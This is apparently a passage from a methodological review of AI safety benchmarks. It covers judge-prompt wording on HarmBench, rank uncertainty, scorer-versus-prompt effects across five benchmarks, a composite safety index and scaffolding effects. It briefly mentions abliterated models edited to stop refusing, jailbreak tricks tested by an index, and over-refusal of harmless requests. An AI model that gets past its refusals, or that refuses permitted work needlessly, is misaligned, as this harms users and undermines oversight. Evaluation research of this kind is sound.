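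Beyond that baseline, the certified rewrites flipped 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts for three small judges. A fourth small judge and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, showed no clear effect. Making the policy more lenient flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts. For DeepSeek's rate to change as it did, at least a fifth of the verdicts on DeepSeek had to flip, more than any small judge's average for certified rewrites. Either Sonnet is unusually sensitive to wording, or Zhang's third phrasings implied a stricter standard. An operator has the same problem in both cases, since few people would notice the difference by reading the two versions.

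### A stable order with an unreliable middle

The ranking changed much less than the rates. Zhang compared the rankings under every pair of wordings and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, which means that about 0.8 of the 15 model pairs swapped order on average.

In the published rates, six of the twelve wordings produce the same order: MiniMax, GPT-4.1, Kimi, Sonnet, GLM-5, DeepSeek. Three others swap two adjacent models, and the remaining three have a tie between adjacent models. Stricter wording mostly raised the higher rates together, which preserved the order.

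But an average over all 15 pairs includes many easy comparisons. Eleven pairs kept the same order under every wording, including all five that involve DeepSeek. All the disagreements and ties were in the other four, the pairs of neighbours above DeepSeek. Two wordings picked at random average 0.8 of a disagreement across those four pairs, so they disagree about each pair roughly a fifth of the time on average. A reader choosing between neighbours therefore has much weaker evidence than a tau of 0.89 suggests.

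Tau also does not measure the size of the gaps. GPT-4.1 and Kimi tied at 3.9% under one wording, but under another GPT-4.1 had 5.2% and Kimi 17.7%. That gap would matter a great deal to a customer, even though neither model overtook the other.

Zhang also tested the order with a bootstrap, randomly redrawing the 400 requests 1,000 times, with repeats allowed. GLM-5 and Sonnet reversed in 83.6% of these resamples, Kimi and Sonnet in 67.9%, GPT-4.1 and Kimi in 55.8%, and GPT-4.1 and MiniMax in 51.5%. Three more pairs reversed in 11% to 17%, and the other eight each reversed in at most 1%.

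Zhang counted a reversal whenever any two of the twelve wordings ranked a pair of models in different orders, so each resample had many chances to produce one. The 83.6% is therefore not the probability that a new wording would put GLM-5 ahead of Sonnet. On the original requests, GLM-5 was ahead under two wordings, Sonnet was ahead under nine, and they tied under one.

Zhang describes both ends of the ranking as stable. This is true of DeepSeek, which came last under all twelve wordings by at least five points. MiniMax came first under eleven wordings and tied with GPT-4.1 under the twelfth, but its first place is less secure because of how often the two swapped places in the resamples.

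The order might have changed more if the models had been closer together. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) compared three open models of similar size on XSTest, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests. It varied the prompt template, the temperature, the number of worked examples and the method of extracting answers. All six possible orders appeared across 48 combinations of settings. Five still appeared when only the settings closest to common defaults were kept.

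### Rank ranges under two wordings

The table gives each model's rank range under two of Zhang's wordings, using the PISA method of counting the models shown to be better and worse than it. Both wordings first give the judge the same role of senior safety evaluator. Wording A, the first row of Zhang's results, then instructs it to check individual claims, while wording B instructs it to apply a rubric to the whole answer. The standard errors assume 400 valid verdicts per model.

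| Model | Rate, wording A | Standard error (points) | Rank range, wording A | Rate, wording B | Rank range, wording B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 2.6% | 0.8 | 1–4 | 0.5% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.0 | 1–5 | 4.5% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 1.0 | 1–5 | 11.6% | 3–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 5.8% | 1.2 | 1–5 | 16.8% | 3–5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 1.3 | 2–5 | 15.0% | 3–5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3% | 1.8 | 6 | 29.0% | 6 |

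With a Bonferroni correction for 15 pairs, a gap has to exceed 2.94 times its standard error. Under wording A, MiniMax and GLM-5 are 5.3 points apart. The standard error of that gap is

$$\sqrt{0.80^2 + 1.35^2} \approx 1.57$$

The gap is 3.4 times its standard error, so it passes. MiniMax and Sonnet are 3.2 points apart, only 2.3 times the standard error of their gap, so that comparison fails. The only other gaps that pass are those between DeepSeek and each of the other five models.

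Each model's range of possible ranks comes from counting how many models are shown to be safer or less safe than it. No model is shown to be safer than MiniMax and two are shown to be less safe, so MiniMax ranks between first and fourth. One model is shown to be safer than GLM-5 and one less safe, so GLM-5 ranks between second and fifth. For GPT-4.1, Kimi and Sonnet, the only difference shown is that each is safer than DeepSeek, so each could rank anywhere from first to fifth. DeepSeek ranks sixth because all five other models are shown to be safer.

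*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same counting rule to certify which models belong in a top group. A model qualifies for the top three only if its worst possible rank is third or better. Under wording A, no model qualifies, so a buyer could not follow a policy of choosing from the three safest models.

Under wording B, Sonnet and GLM-5 change places. The gap between them is 1.8 points, or 0.7 times its standard error, so neither wording establishes which of the two is safer. The larger change is that the test can now separate 12 of the 15 pairs, compared with six under wording A. MiniMax is now alone in first place, and GPT-4.1 is second.

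Both columns describe the same answers from the same models. Each set of ranges accounts for chance in which requests the test includes, but not for the choice of wording. An operator who publishes only wording B's ranges would show readers a clear first and second place that wording A does not support. The clearer separation does not mean wording B is more accurate, because a judge that consistently labels harmless answers as harmful can also produce large, statistically significant gaps.

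The ranges above are calculated as if the six sets of answers were independent samples, which is an approximation because all the models saw the same requests. If the models tend to fail on the same requests, the ranges are too wide, and the formulas for paired comparisons in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) would narrow them. For example, under wording A, MiniMax gave about 10 harmful answers and Sonnet about 23. If Sonnet also failed all 10 requests that MiniMax failed, the two models would differ only on the other 13, all of which Sonnet failed. That difference would be significant even after the correction, and MiniMax's range would narrow to first to third.

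Neuhof and Benjamini use paired tests and replace Bonferroni's correction with Holm's, which relaxes the threshold as it confirms the largest differences. Holm's correction leaves every range under wording A unchanged. They also suggest setting a margin below which a difference is too small to matter in practice. With a two-point margin, DeepSeek would no longer be demonstrably worse than GLM-5 under wording A, but it would still be demonstrably worse than the other four.

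### Copyright requests

Most of the variation in the rates came from copyright requests, whose harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points across the twelve wordings. The next largest swing was 5.4 points, for misinformation. The rate for harassment did not change, because the judge labelled no harassment answer harmful under any wording.

Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so a swing of that size can move a model's overall rate by about 10 points. The average rate of all six models ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, and copyright could account for most of that 12-point difference.

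Zhang attributes this to reasonable disagreement about whether, for example, a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The definition of harm as "specific information that someone could act on" makes the disagreement worse, because it suits instructions for a weapon but hardly applies to song lyrics.

The original evaluation in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by scoring copyright requests with a separate program that checks whether the answer contains the protected text. Restoring that check, or reporting copyright results separately, would probably make the overall rate much less sensitive to the wording of the judge instructions.

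The original classifier for the other requests also used a different standard from Zhang's. It counted a clear attempt to help as harmful even if the resulting code didn't work, so that a model would not look safe just because it was incompetent.

### Three judges instead of one

In a second experiment, Zhang divided the twelve wordings among three judge models. Sonnet used four of the claim-by-claim wordings, MiniMax M2 used four of the whole-answer wordings, and GLM-5 used the third phrasing of each combination. Average tau fell to 0.74, or about two swapped pairs in 15. Agreement on individual answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance), fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

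The fall can't be attributed to the judge models alone, because each judge used different wordings. Sonnet was the strictest of the three when the wordings matched. GLM-5 rated an average of 14.2% of responses harmful under its four wordings, while Sonnet rated about 17% harmful under the same four in the main experiment. MiniMax averaged 8.6% under its four, compared with about 12% for Sonnet. Under its own wordings, Sonnet averaged 7.9%, the lowest of the three. To separate the effect of the judge from that of the wording, Zhang would have had to run every wording on every judge.

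### Which verdicts are right

Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can show that the wordings give different results but not which wording is most accurate. DeepSeek's true rate could be near 13%, near 37% or outside that range.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge, and its verdicts on whether an answer gave harmful help agreed closely with human ones (kappa 0.86). That supports using Sonnet with that study's instructions, but it doesn't show which of Zhang's twelve sets of instructions is best. Having people label the answers whose verdicts change with the instructions would be an inexpensive way to find out, provided they first agreed on what counts as harm for copyright.

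That study also left out models from the judge's own developer. But Zhang ranked Sonnet using Sonnet's own verdicts, and all three judges in the second experiment were also ranked. Sonnet labelled up to 21.9% of its own answers harmful, so it was not always lenient, but it could still have judged its own answers more leniently than those of other models. Under wording A, eight fewer harmful verdicts on its own answers would have lowered its rate by two points and moved it from fourth place to second.

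A commercial judge also makes old results harder to reproduce. HarmBench's designers preferred an open classifier partly because closed models can change without notice or disappear. Tamba points out that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, so an operator who moved to either model could not keep the old configuration.

### One answer per request

Zhang collected a single answer to each request, so running the models again might have produced a different ranking. Larsen's December 2025 study gives an idea of how much answers vary between runs. Larsen tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 876 prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled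 the resulting 70,080 answers as refusal, partial help or compliance.

Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers. Many of these differences involved partial help. The average share was 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and 11.4% when Larsen counted it as refusal.

For Llama, with a larger Llama model as judge, a single answer matched the most common label among five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. This suggests that Zhang's choice of temperature 0 limited the problem, although Larsen's models were much smaller than most of Zhang's. Zhang's rates may therefore not describe models that customers run at higher temperatures.

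Even at temperature 0, models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt. Llama gave identical answers in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. Larsen attributes the differences mainly to small rounding errors in the hardware. The judge also labelled identical answers inconsistently for nine of Qwen's 154 prompts with identical answers and one of Llama's 643.

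Larsen did not measure the effect on rankings, but a rough calculation shows its likely size. If a model were equally likely to answer harmfully or refuse on 40 of 400 requests, and consistent on the rest, its rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the gap between two such models would vary with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. GPT-4.1, Kimi and Sonnet were within 1.9 points of one another under wording A, so a rerun could easily reorder them. The rank ranges above already allow for this, because the standard error of a rate based on one answer per request includes variation from both the choice of requests and the randomness of the answers.

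Repeated answers also matter because an attacker can try again. In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 model-prompt pairs (13%) produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers. For half of those, an attacker would need about two attempts or fewer on average.

Two different models can have the same harmful-response rate when each request is tried only once. Suppose one model always complies with the same 10% of requests and always refuses the rest, while another has a 10% chance of complying with any request. Both have a harmful-response rate of 10%. After ten attempts at every request, the first model will have complied with 10% of them at least once, and the second with about 65%.

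## Five harm benchmarks with their prompts and scorers exchanged

Zhang changed only the judge's instructions, and only on HarmBench. Safety benchmarks usually differ in both their prompts and their scorers, so when two of them rate a model differently, it is hard to tell which caused the difference. In November 2026, Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the prompts from the scorers in five benchmarks and scored the answers to every prompt set with every scorer.

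### Similar policies, different scorers

All five benchmarks take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. But their scorers apply very different standards. The last column of the table gives the average result for 13 models when each scorer judged answers to its own benchmark's prompts.

| Benchmark | Judge | What the scorer looks for | Average result |
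|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises ethical concerns | 57% harmful |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Degree of policy violation, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Specific harmful details | 20% harmful |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any level of answer | 97% harmful |

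StrongREJECT's scale shows how much a scorer can build into one number. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had the judge decide whether the model refused, then rate the answer for how specific and how convincing it was. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

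A fluent but vague answer might get 0.25 for being specific and 0.75 for being convincing, giving it a score of 0.5. A scorer that checks for ethical concerns could count the same answer as fully harmful, and one that requires specific details could count it as harmless.

The versions in the study differ slightly from the originals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the judge for HEx-PHI and counted only a score of 5 as harmful. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a smaller judge and also counted scores of 4.

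### Changing one part at a time

ForbiddenQuestions gave a harmful-response rate of 97% and JailbreakBench gave 20%. The gap came mainly from ForbiddenQuestions' harsher scorer rather than more provocative prompts. Scoring the answers to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts with JailbreakBench's scorer lowered the rate by about 85 points, to about 12%. Then switching to JailbreakBench's prompts raised it by about 8 points.

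Five prompt sets and five scorers give 25 combinations, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran all of them on 13 open models. Four were standard chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. Three were "abliterated", meaning edited to stop them refusing, and six were popular fine-tuned versions, some specialised in finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, at a temperature of 0.6. As in Zhang's experiment, every scorer judged that same answer.

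The ForbiddenQuestions scorer called nearly everything harmful on the other prompt sets too, so its scores barely differed between models. The researchers excluded it from comparisons that depended on those differences, but kept its prompts. On those prompts, the other four scorers gave average harm rates of about 45% (StrongREJECT), 35% (HarmEval), 29% (HEx-PHI) and 12% (JailbreakBench). The standard deviation of these four rates is 12 points, and including the fifth scorer would raise it to 29.

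Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated this spread for each model as a standard deviation. The median was 15.5 percentage points when they changed the scorer and kept the prompts, and 9.9 points when they changed the prompts and kept the scorer.

The evidence that scorers matter more than prompts is weaker than these medians suggest. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models. If scorers and prompts mattered equally, scorers would have the larger effect for at least eight models about 29% of the time. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a test that also accounts for the size of each difference and got a p-value of 0.05. But that test was one-sided, checking only whether scorers had the larger effect, and a two-sided test would give about 0.10. The models are also related to one another, since the abliterated ones include versions of Llama and Qwen3, so they provide fewer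 than 13 independent observations. The researchers call their result suggestive.

The choice of benchmarks also favours this result. All five prompt sets cover similar policies, and some share material. About 18% of JailbreakBench's prompts and 10% of StrongREJECT's come from an older collection, AdvBench, and another 10% of StrongREJECT's come from the ForbiddenQuestions team. Prompt sets that differed more, for instance because one disguised its requests, would probably produce a larger spread. The study does establish that the scorer can change a rate by tens of points, regardless of whether prompts or scorers matter more on average.

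### What makes a scorer or a prompt set stable

JailbreakBench's scorer gave the steadiest rates across prompt sets, with an average standard deviation of 5.6 points, followed by HEx-PHI's with 9.0, HarmEval's with 13.9 and StrongREJECT's with 14.2. Khan and Hadfield-Menell credit strict thresholds and explicit rubrics for this stability. They may be right, but a scorer that seldom finds harm also has less room to vary. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer would also look stable by this measure because its rates stayed near 100% on every prompt set, but stability is useful only if a scorer can still distinguish between models.

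Scores varied least between scorers for answers to the StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench prompts, with average standard deviations of about 11 points, and most for answers to HarmEval's, with 20. Souly and colleagues chose StrongREJECT prompts with specific answers that a person could check. HarmEval, introduced in *SafeInfer* (2024), instead consists of prompts that a toxicity filter rated at 0.7 or higher. A prompt can use very offensive language without having a clearly dangerous answer, so the score depends more on which scorer is used.

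The study always exchanged whole scorers, so it can't show which part of a scorer matters most. The three scorers that use GPT-4o-mini as their judge provide a partial clue. Their scores on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts still ranged from 29% to 45%, so at least 16 points of difference came from something other than the judge model. Zhang's rewordings had a similar effect with a single judge.

### Nine positions for one model

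Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the 13 models under each of the 20 combinations left after excluding the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. Gemma 2 always ranked between first and third, and two of the abliterated models always ranked between 10th and 13th. These three were among the six most stable models, whose ranks had standard deviations of less than 0.8.

The other seven models had average ranks between 3.5 and 8.1, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6. The least stable was WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, which moved across nine positions. Meditron3, a medical model, and Llama-Finance-8B each moved across six. A company looking for a specialised model would have to choose from this group.

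Fine-tuned models may be harder to rank because fine-tuning has partly undone their safety training. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A model that partly complies, or complies with a warning, gives the kind of answer that scorers disagree on. The study doesn't test this explanation.

The nine-position range runs from the lowest to the highest of 20 results, so it is not a confidence range like those for PISA, and some of it is due to chance. A model with a true rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 points on JailbreakBench's 100 prompts, which could move it past several close neighbours. Reusing the same answers removes this noise when only the scorer changes, but not when the prompts change. Sampling several answers per prompt and reporting rank ranges for each combination would have shown how much of the movement came from the protocol.

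### Do benchmarks agree about the same kind of harm?

A leaderboard might publish separate rankings for fraud, privacy or malware. To check whether such rankings would be valid, Khan and Hadfield-Menell used a test that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959, which compares two correlations. The convergent correlation measures how closely different benchmarks agree on the order of the models for the same harm, such as fraud. The discriminant correlation measures how closely a benchmark's fraud ranking matches its rankings for other harms. If "fraud" refers to something distinct that several benchmarks can measure, the convergent correlation should be higher.

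Both are averages of Spearman's correlation, which has the same scale as Kendall's tau but uses the distance $d$ between each model's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

| Harm category | Convergent | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
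| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

With 13 models, a correlation of 0.842 between two benchmarks' fraud rankings means that a model's rank typically differs by about two places. For privacy, the correlation of 0.290 means a typical difference of about four and a half places, compared with a little over five for two random orders. A model's privacy rank on one benchmark is therefore a very weak predictor of its privacy rank on another.

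Fraud passes the test and malware fails it, but both margins are less than 0.03. A correlation of 0.84 among 13 models has a standard error of about 0.08, so the data don't justify treating the two categories differently. The first six rows are better read as one group, in which benchmarks agree well, and almost equally well across different harms. A separate fraud ranking would therefore be reproducible but would mostly repeat the malware ranking. The abliterated models contribute to this agreement because they tend to come last for every kind of harm, which raises all the correlations.

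Small samples are unlikely to explain the gap of almost 0.4 in the privacy result. JailbreakBench has only about ten prompts per category, which makes each category's ranking noisy. But noise would weaken both correlations, and privacy rankings still correlated at 0.685 with other rankings from the same benchmark. More likely, "privacy" covers different harms in different benchmarks. One privacy prompt in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) requests a phishing email to steal passwords, which could equally count as fraud. Questions about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information were among the prompts on which Khan and Hadfield-Menell's scorers disagreed most. Some scorers counted an explanation as harmful, while others did so only if it gave steps that someone could follow.

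An operator could therefore publish a fraud ranking from one benchmark and be reasonably confident that another would give a similar order. For a privacy ranking, the operator would need to name the benchmark and the behaviour it covers. Even then, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HELM Safety's HarmBench score, warns that category labels alone don't show why a model passes or fails.

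### A check on larger and newer models

Results from small open models are weak evidence about the systems most people use. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also found a smaller difference between scorer and prompt effects in the four standard chat models than in the altered ones. Larger, more consistent models might show even less disagreement.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results on 56 benchmarks for 53 models, including closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked models differently, and did so far more than benchmarks of reasoning or knowledge. The average correlation between safety benchmarks was 0.21 lower than between capability benchmarks for models released before October 2024, and 0.38 lower for newer models. Whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge was a better predictor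 of how similar their rankings were than whether they claimed to measure the same concept.

Changing the judge model mattered less. When Desai and colleagues replaced the judge on four benchmarks with another model, none of their main statistics changed by more than 0.06. These statistics are averages over many pairs of benchmarks, so individual rankings could have moved more, but the result is consistent with the hint from the GPT-4o-mini scorers that the rubric may matter more than the model applying it. The researchers point out that benchmarks may also agree weakly because safety consists of several distinct properties. If so, combining those properties into one score would be a problem. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, estimated the reliability of one combined score at 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

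### What the data support publishing

Khan and Hadfield-Menell mainly propose that anyone who reports a safety score should publish the full scoring configuration. That includes the judge and its version, its settings, the instructions, rubric, scale and cut-off, any policy text or examples it receives, evidence of its accuracy, and the rule for combining results. Their data strongly support this, since with the ForbiddenQuestions prompts a developer could truthfully report a rate of 12% or 45% for the same set of answers. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, but the researchers note that such rules leave developers considerable freedom to choose the scorer. The study itself leaves out one of these details. It gives the cut-off that turned HEx-PHI's scores into harmful or not harmful, but none for StrongREJECT.

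Publishing the configuration lets others reproduce a score but doesn't show whether the score would hold under a different configuration. The researchers therefore also want developers to list the protocols they considered and report results under alternatives. This second step is more useful for a ranking, because seeing WiroAI-Finance move across nine positions tells a reader more than a single scorer's rubric does. The data also show disagreement over HarmEval's prompts, which is just as much reason to publish the prompts, or at least how the designers selected them.

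Their second proposal, to keep recalibrating judges as models change, has less support. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer shows that operators should check a judge on current answers before using it. But the study has no results from different dates and no human labels, so it can't show that this judge was once accurate and later became less so.

Comparing the scorers with human ratings would not settle the disagreement either. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with the majority of three experts on 90.7% of 300 examples, and Souly and colleagues found that StrongREJECT's scorer tracked human ratings closely. Yet those two scorers gave 12% and 45% on the same answers, plausibly because the people in each study applied different definitions of harm. Operators should also report how often the judge wrongly flags safe behaviour. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that always answering "unsafe"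 beat five of the systems tested on R-Judge, which tests whether models can recognise unsafe actions by AI agents.

The third proposal is to limit safety claims to the kinds of harm for which there is evidence. The results for privacy, political campaigning and hate justify it. The researchers also advise using at least two benchmarks for claims about illegal activity, malware and financial advice, which narrowly failed their test. This is sensible, but the data give no reason to exempt fraud or physical harm, which passed by equally small margins.

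## Combining benchmarks into one safety score

Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that safety benchmarks often rank different models as safest, but a buyer who has to pick one model would rather have a single score. A composite index provides one, but its ranking depends on which benchmarks its designers chose and how much weight they gave each one.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models on ability, speed and price, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index's five evaluations. Four are the company's own versions of the public benchmarks OR-Bench, FORTRESS, CyberSecEval and Iris Safety, so their scores may differ from those on the original leaderboards. The company built the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether models still refuse when users try common tricks to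 get past refusals.

The index tests for needless refusals as well as harmful answers. FORTRESS pairs every malicious prompt with a harmless counterpart, according to Scale Labs. A model that refuses both has probably reacted to the topic rather than the request. OR-Bench supplies harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

Artificial Analysis chose harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, including cyberattacks, self-harm, threats to children, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This avoids some of the categories in which Khan and Hadfield-Menell found the least agreement between benchmarks, but a high score is therefore no evidence of how a model handles the omitted topics.

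Industry partners helped identify the harms of most concern. Some of them, including NVIDIA and Microsoft, also develop models, so they have an interest in what a safety index measures.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models on its own machines without safety filters, which is how a determined attacker would reach them. But a closed model's refusal rate can include requests that the developer's filters blocked, while an open model's includes only requests that the model itself refused. A company that runs an open model behind its own filters would have a safer system than the index suggests.

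### How much a refusal is worth

Artificial Analysis combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, because a model that refused every request would rank first if only refusals counted. This "refusal-weighted mean" gives refusals more weight because the harms are so serious, and the choice of weight can change which model ranks first.

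Suppose that model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 88% and answers 95%. A leads by 7 points on refusals and B by 25 points on answers. With an ordinary weighted average, they change places when the weight on refusals is

$$w^* = \frac{25}{7+25} \approx 0.78$$

| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B | A model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
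| 50% | 82.5 | 91.5 | 50 |
| 70% | 87.5 | 90.1 | 70 |
| 80% | 90.0 | 89.4 | 80 |
| 90% | 92.5 | 88.7 | 90 |

Weights of 70% and 80% would both fit the description "refusal-weighted", but they produce different winners. At 90%, even the useless model in the last column beats B. Artificial Analysis combined the two rates to avoid this problem.

Sampling error leaves the order of A and B in doubt over a range of weights centered on the one at which their scores cross. If each rate comes from 400 independent prompts, the difference between their scores is not statistically significant for any weight between about 69% and 88%.

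The right weight also depends on the buyer. A service might receive 100 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones that look similar. Model A would answer 5 of the harmful requests and refuse 3,000 of the harmless ones, while Model B would answer 12 and refuse 500. Choosing A prevents seven harmful answers but causes 2,500 more refusals of harmless requests, or about 357 for each harmful answer prevented. That may be a good trade if the harmful answers concern biological weapons. It would be a bad one for a security company whose staff regularly ask about malware, if most of the harmful answers repeat textbook material.

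Another averaging rule would penalise the useless model more heavily. HiveTrace, whose leaderboard scores how well systems separate harmful content from safe content, takes the harmonic mean of the two success rates $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Under this rule, a model that refuses everything scores zero, A scores 80.6 and B scores 91.4. HiveTrace combines datasets in the same way, so that high scores on easy datasets can't hide a poor result on a hard one. But one faulty or very noisy dataset can pull down the whole score.

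### New versions of an index

Artificial Analysis numbers the versions of its other indexes. According to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, it announced version 4.2 of its Intelligence Index, which measures general ability, on 4 September 2026 and version 4.3 three days later. Version 4.3 replaced one test and upgraded another. By version 5.0.1 the index had nine evaluations, and Artificial Analysis publishes the weight of each.

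One of those nine, a test of office work, scores models relative to one another, as Chatbot Arena does, so a model's score can shift when others are added. The company freezes each model's score on this test when the model enters the index, so adding a new model does not change the older models' totals.

The Decision Index, for models that classify documents and make similar choices, changed much more in November. In version 2, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new headline score and gave 60% of the weight to three new tests. It cut the weights of three old tests and removed WildGuardTest, which covers recognising harmful content, because so many models did well on it. The company announced that one model "narrowly leads" version 2 with 73 points, but another also had 73 and a third had 72. Artificial Analysis now uses version 2.1 and lists the weight of each of its six evaluations.

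The Safety Index launched without a version number. Artificial Analysis already plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks, and it may have to replace tests that become too easy. That could happen soon, because developers train their models to refuse exactly the kinds of request that nearly everyone condemns. The company has kept the launch results in the original article, separate from the live leaderboard, so readers can compare the two.

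### Four benchmarks, run in four ways

Researchers can measure how much an index depends on its choice of benchmarks. Gringras tried to do this with six models and four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and a third benchmark tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The fourth mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that look harmful.

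Each model answered the 2,617 questions in four ways. In the first, it answered directly, and in the second, it worked in a loop with simple tools such as a calculator. In the third, a second copy of the model criticised its answer, and it could then revise it. In the fourth, called map-reduce, it split the question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results. Programs that organise a model's work like this are called scaffolds. After exclusions, the October 2026 version of the study had 60,112 scored answers.

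The table gives the share of answers scored as safe for the five models with results on all four benchmarks.

| Model | Direct | With tools | With critic | Map-reduce | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 69.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 72.6% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 70.1% | 69.0% | 66.8% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 69.4% | 70.8% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
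| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 71.2% | 70.8% | 55.1% | 66.8% |

Only Opus has the same rank in all four columns. Llama is last when the models answer directly and second under map-reduce. Kendall's tau between those two rankings is 0.2. Some of this reordering is noise, since Llama, Mistral and GPT-5.2 are within 1.4 points of one another under map-reduce.

Part of the drop in scores under map-reduce also comes from the test design. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the model calls that answered each part of a question seldom saw the answer options. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions, four of the five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their lost score, but Llama recovered none. A composite score that includes the map-reduce column therefore partly measures how well a model handles badly divided questions.

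The sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro, had the highest direct score, 89.6%, but it had no valid results for sycophancy, the benchmark on which the other models did worst. To match Opus's combined score on all four benchmarks, Gemini would have needed to resist sycophancy on about two-thirds of the questions. Opus, the best of the others, did so on 49%. Gemini's lead could therefore be entirely due to the missing benchmark.

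Because every question counts equally, the averages also weight benchmarks by size rather than importance. BBQ and TruthfulQA have about 800 questions each and get 31% of the weight apiece, while the other two get 19% each. In the fourth benchmark, a model should refuse 125 prompts and answer 375, so refusals get only a quarter of that benchmark's weight.

On that benchmark, the weight given to refusals determines whether Llama's score rises or falls under map-reduce. Llama refused 83.2% of the harmful prompts under map-reduce, down from 94.4%, but the study's totals imply that it also answered about 94% of the harmless ones, up from 78%. Its score therefore rose by about nine points. It would have fallen by about five if refusals had carried 78% of the weight.

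### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers use generalizability theory to ask whether students' marks would keep the same pattern with other examiners and other questions. Gringras applied it to models, with scaffolds and benchmarks in place of examiners and questions. The result is a coefficient, $G$, which is the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models:

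$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mb}}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{msb}}{n_s n_b}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance of the models' true averages over all the scaffolds and benchmarks that someone might have chosen. The next two terms measure how much the models' relative scores change from one scaffold to another ($\sigma^2_{ms}$) and from one benchmark to another ($\sigma^2_{mb}$). The last term contains everything else, including chance. The study has four scaffolds ($n_s$) and four benchmarks ($n_b$). A benchmark that is equally hard for every model does not lower $G$, because it leaves the gaps between the models unchanged.

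Gringras estimated $G$ at 0.251. He estimated $\sigma^2_m$ at about 0.00069, so the models' true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points. Together, the two estimates imply that the choice of scaffolds and benchmarks, along with chance, adds an error with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Most of this error comes from models doing well on some benchmarks and badly on others.

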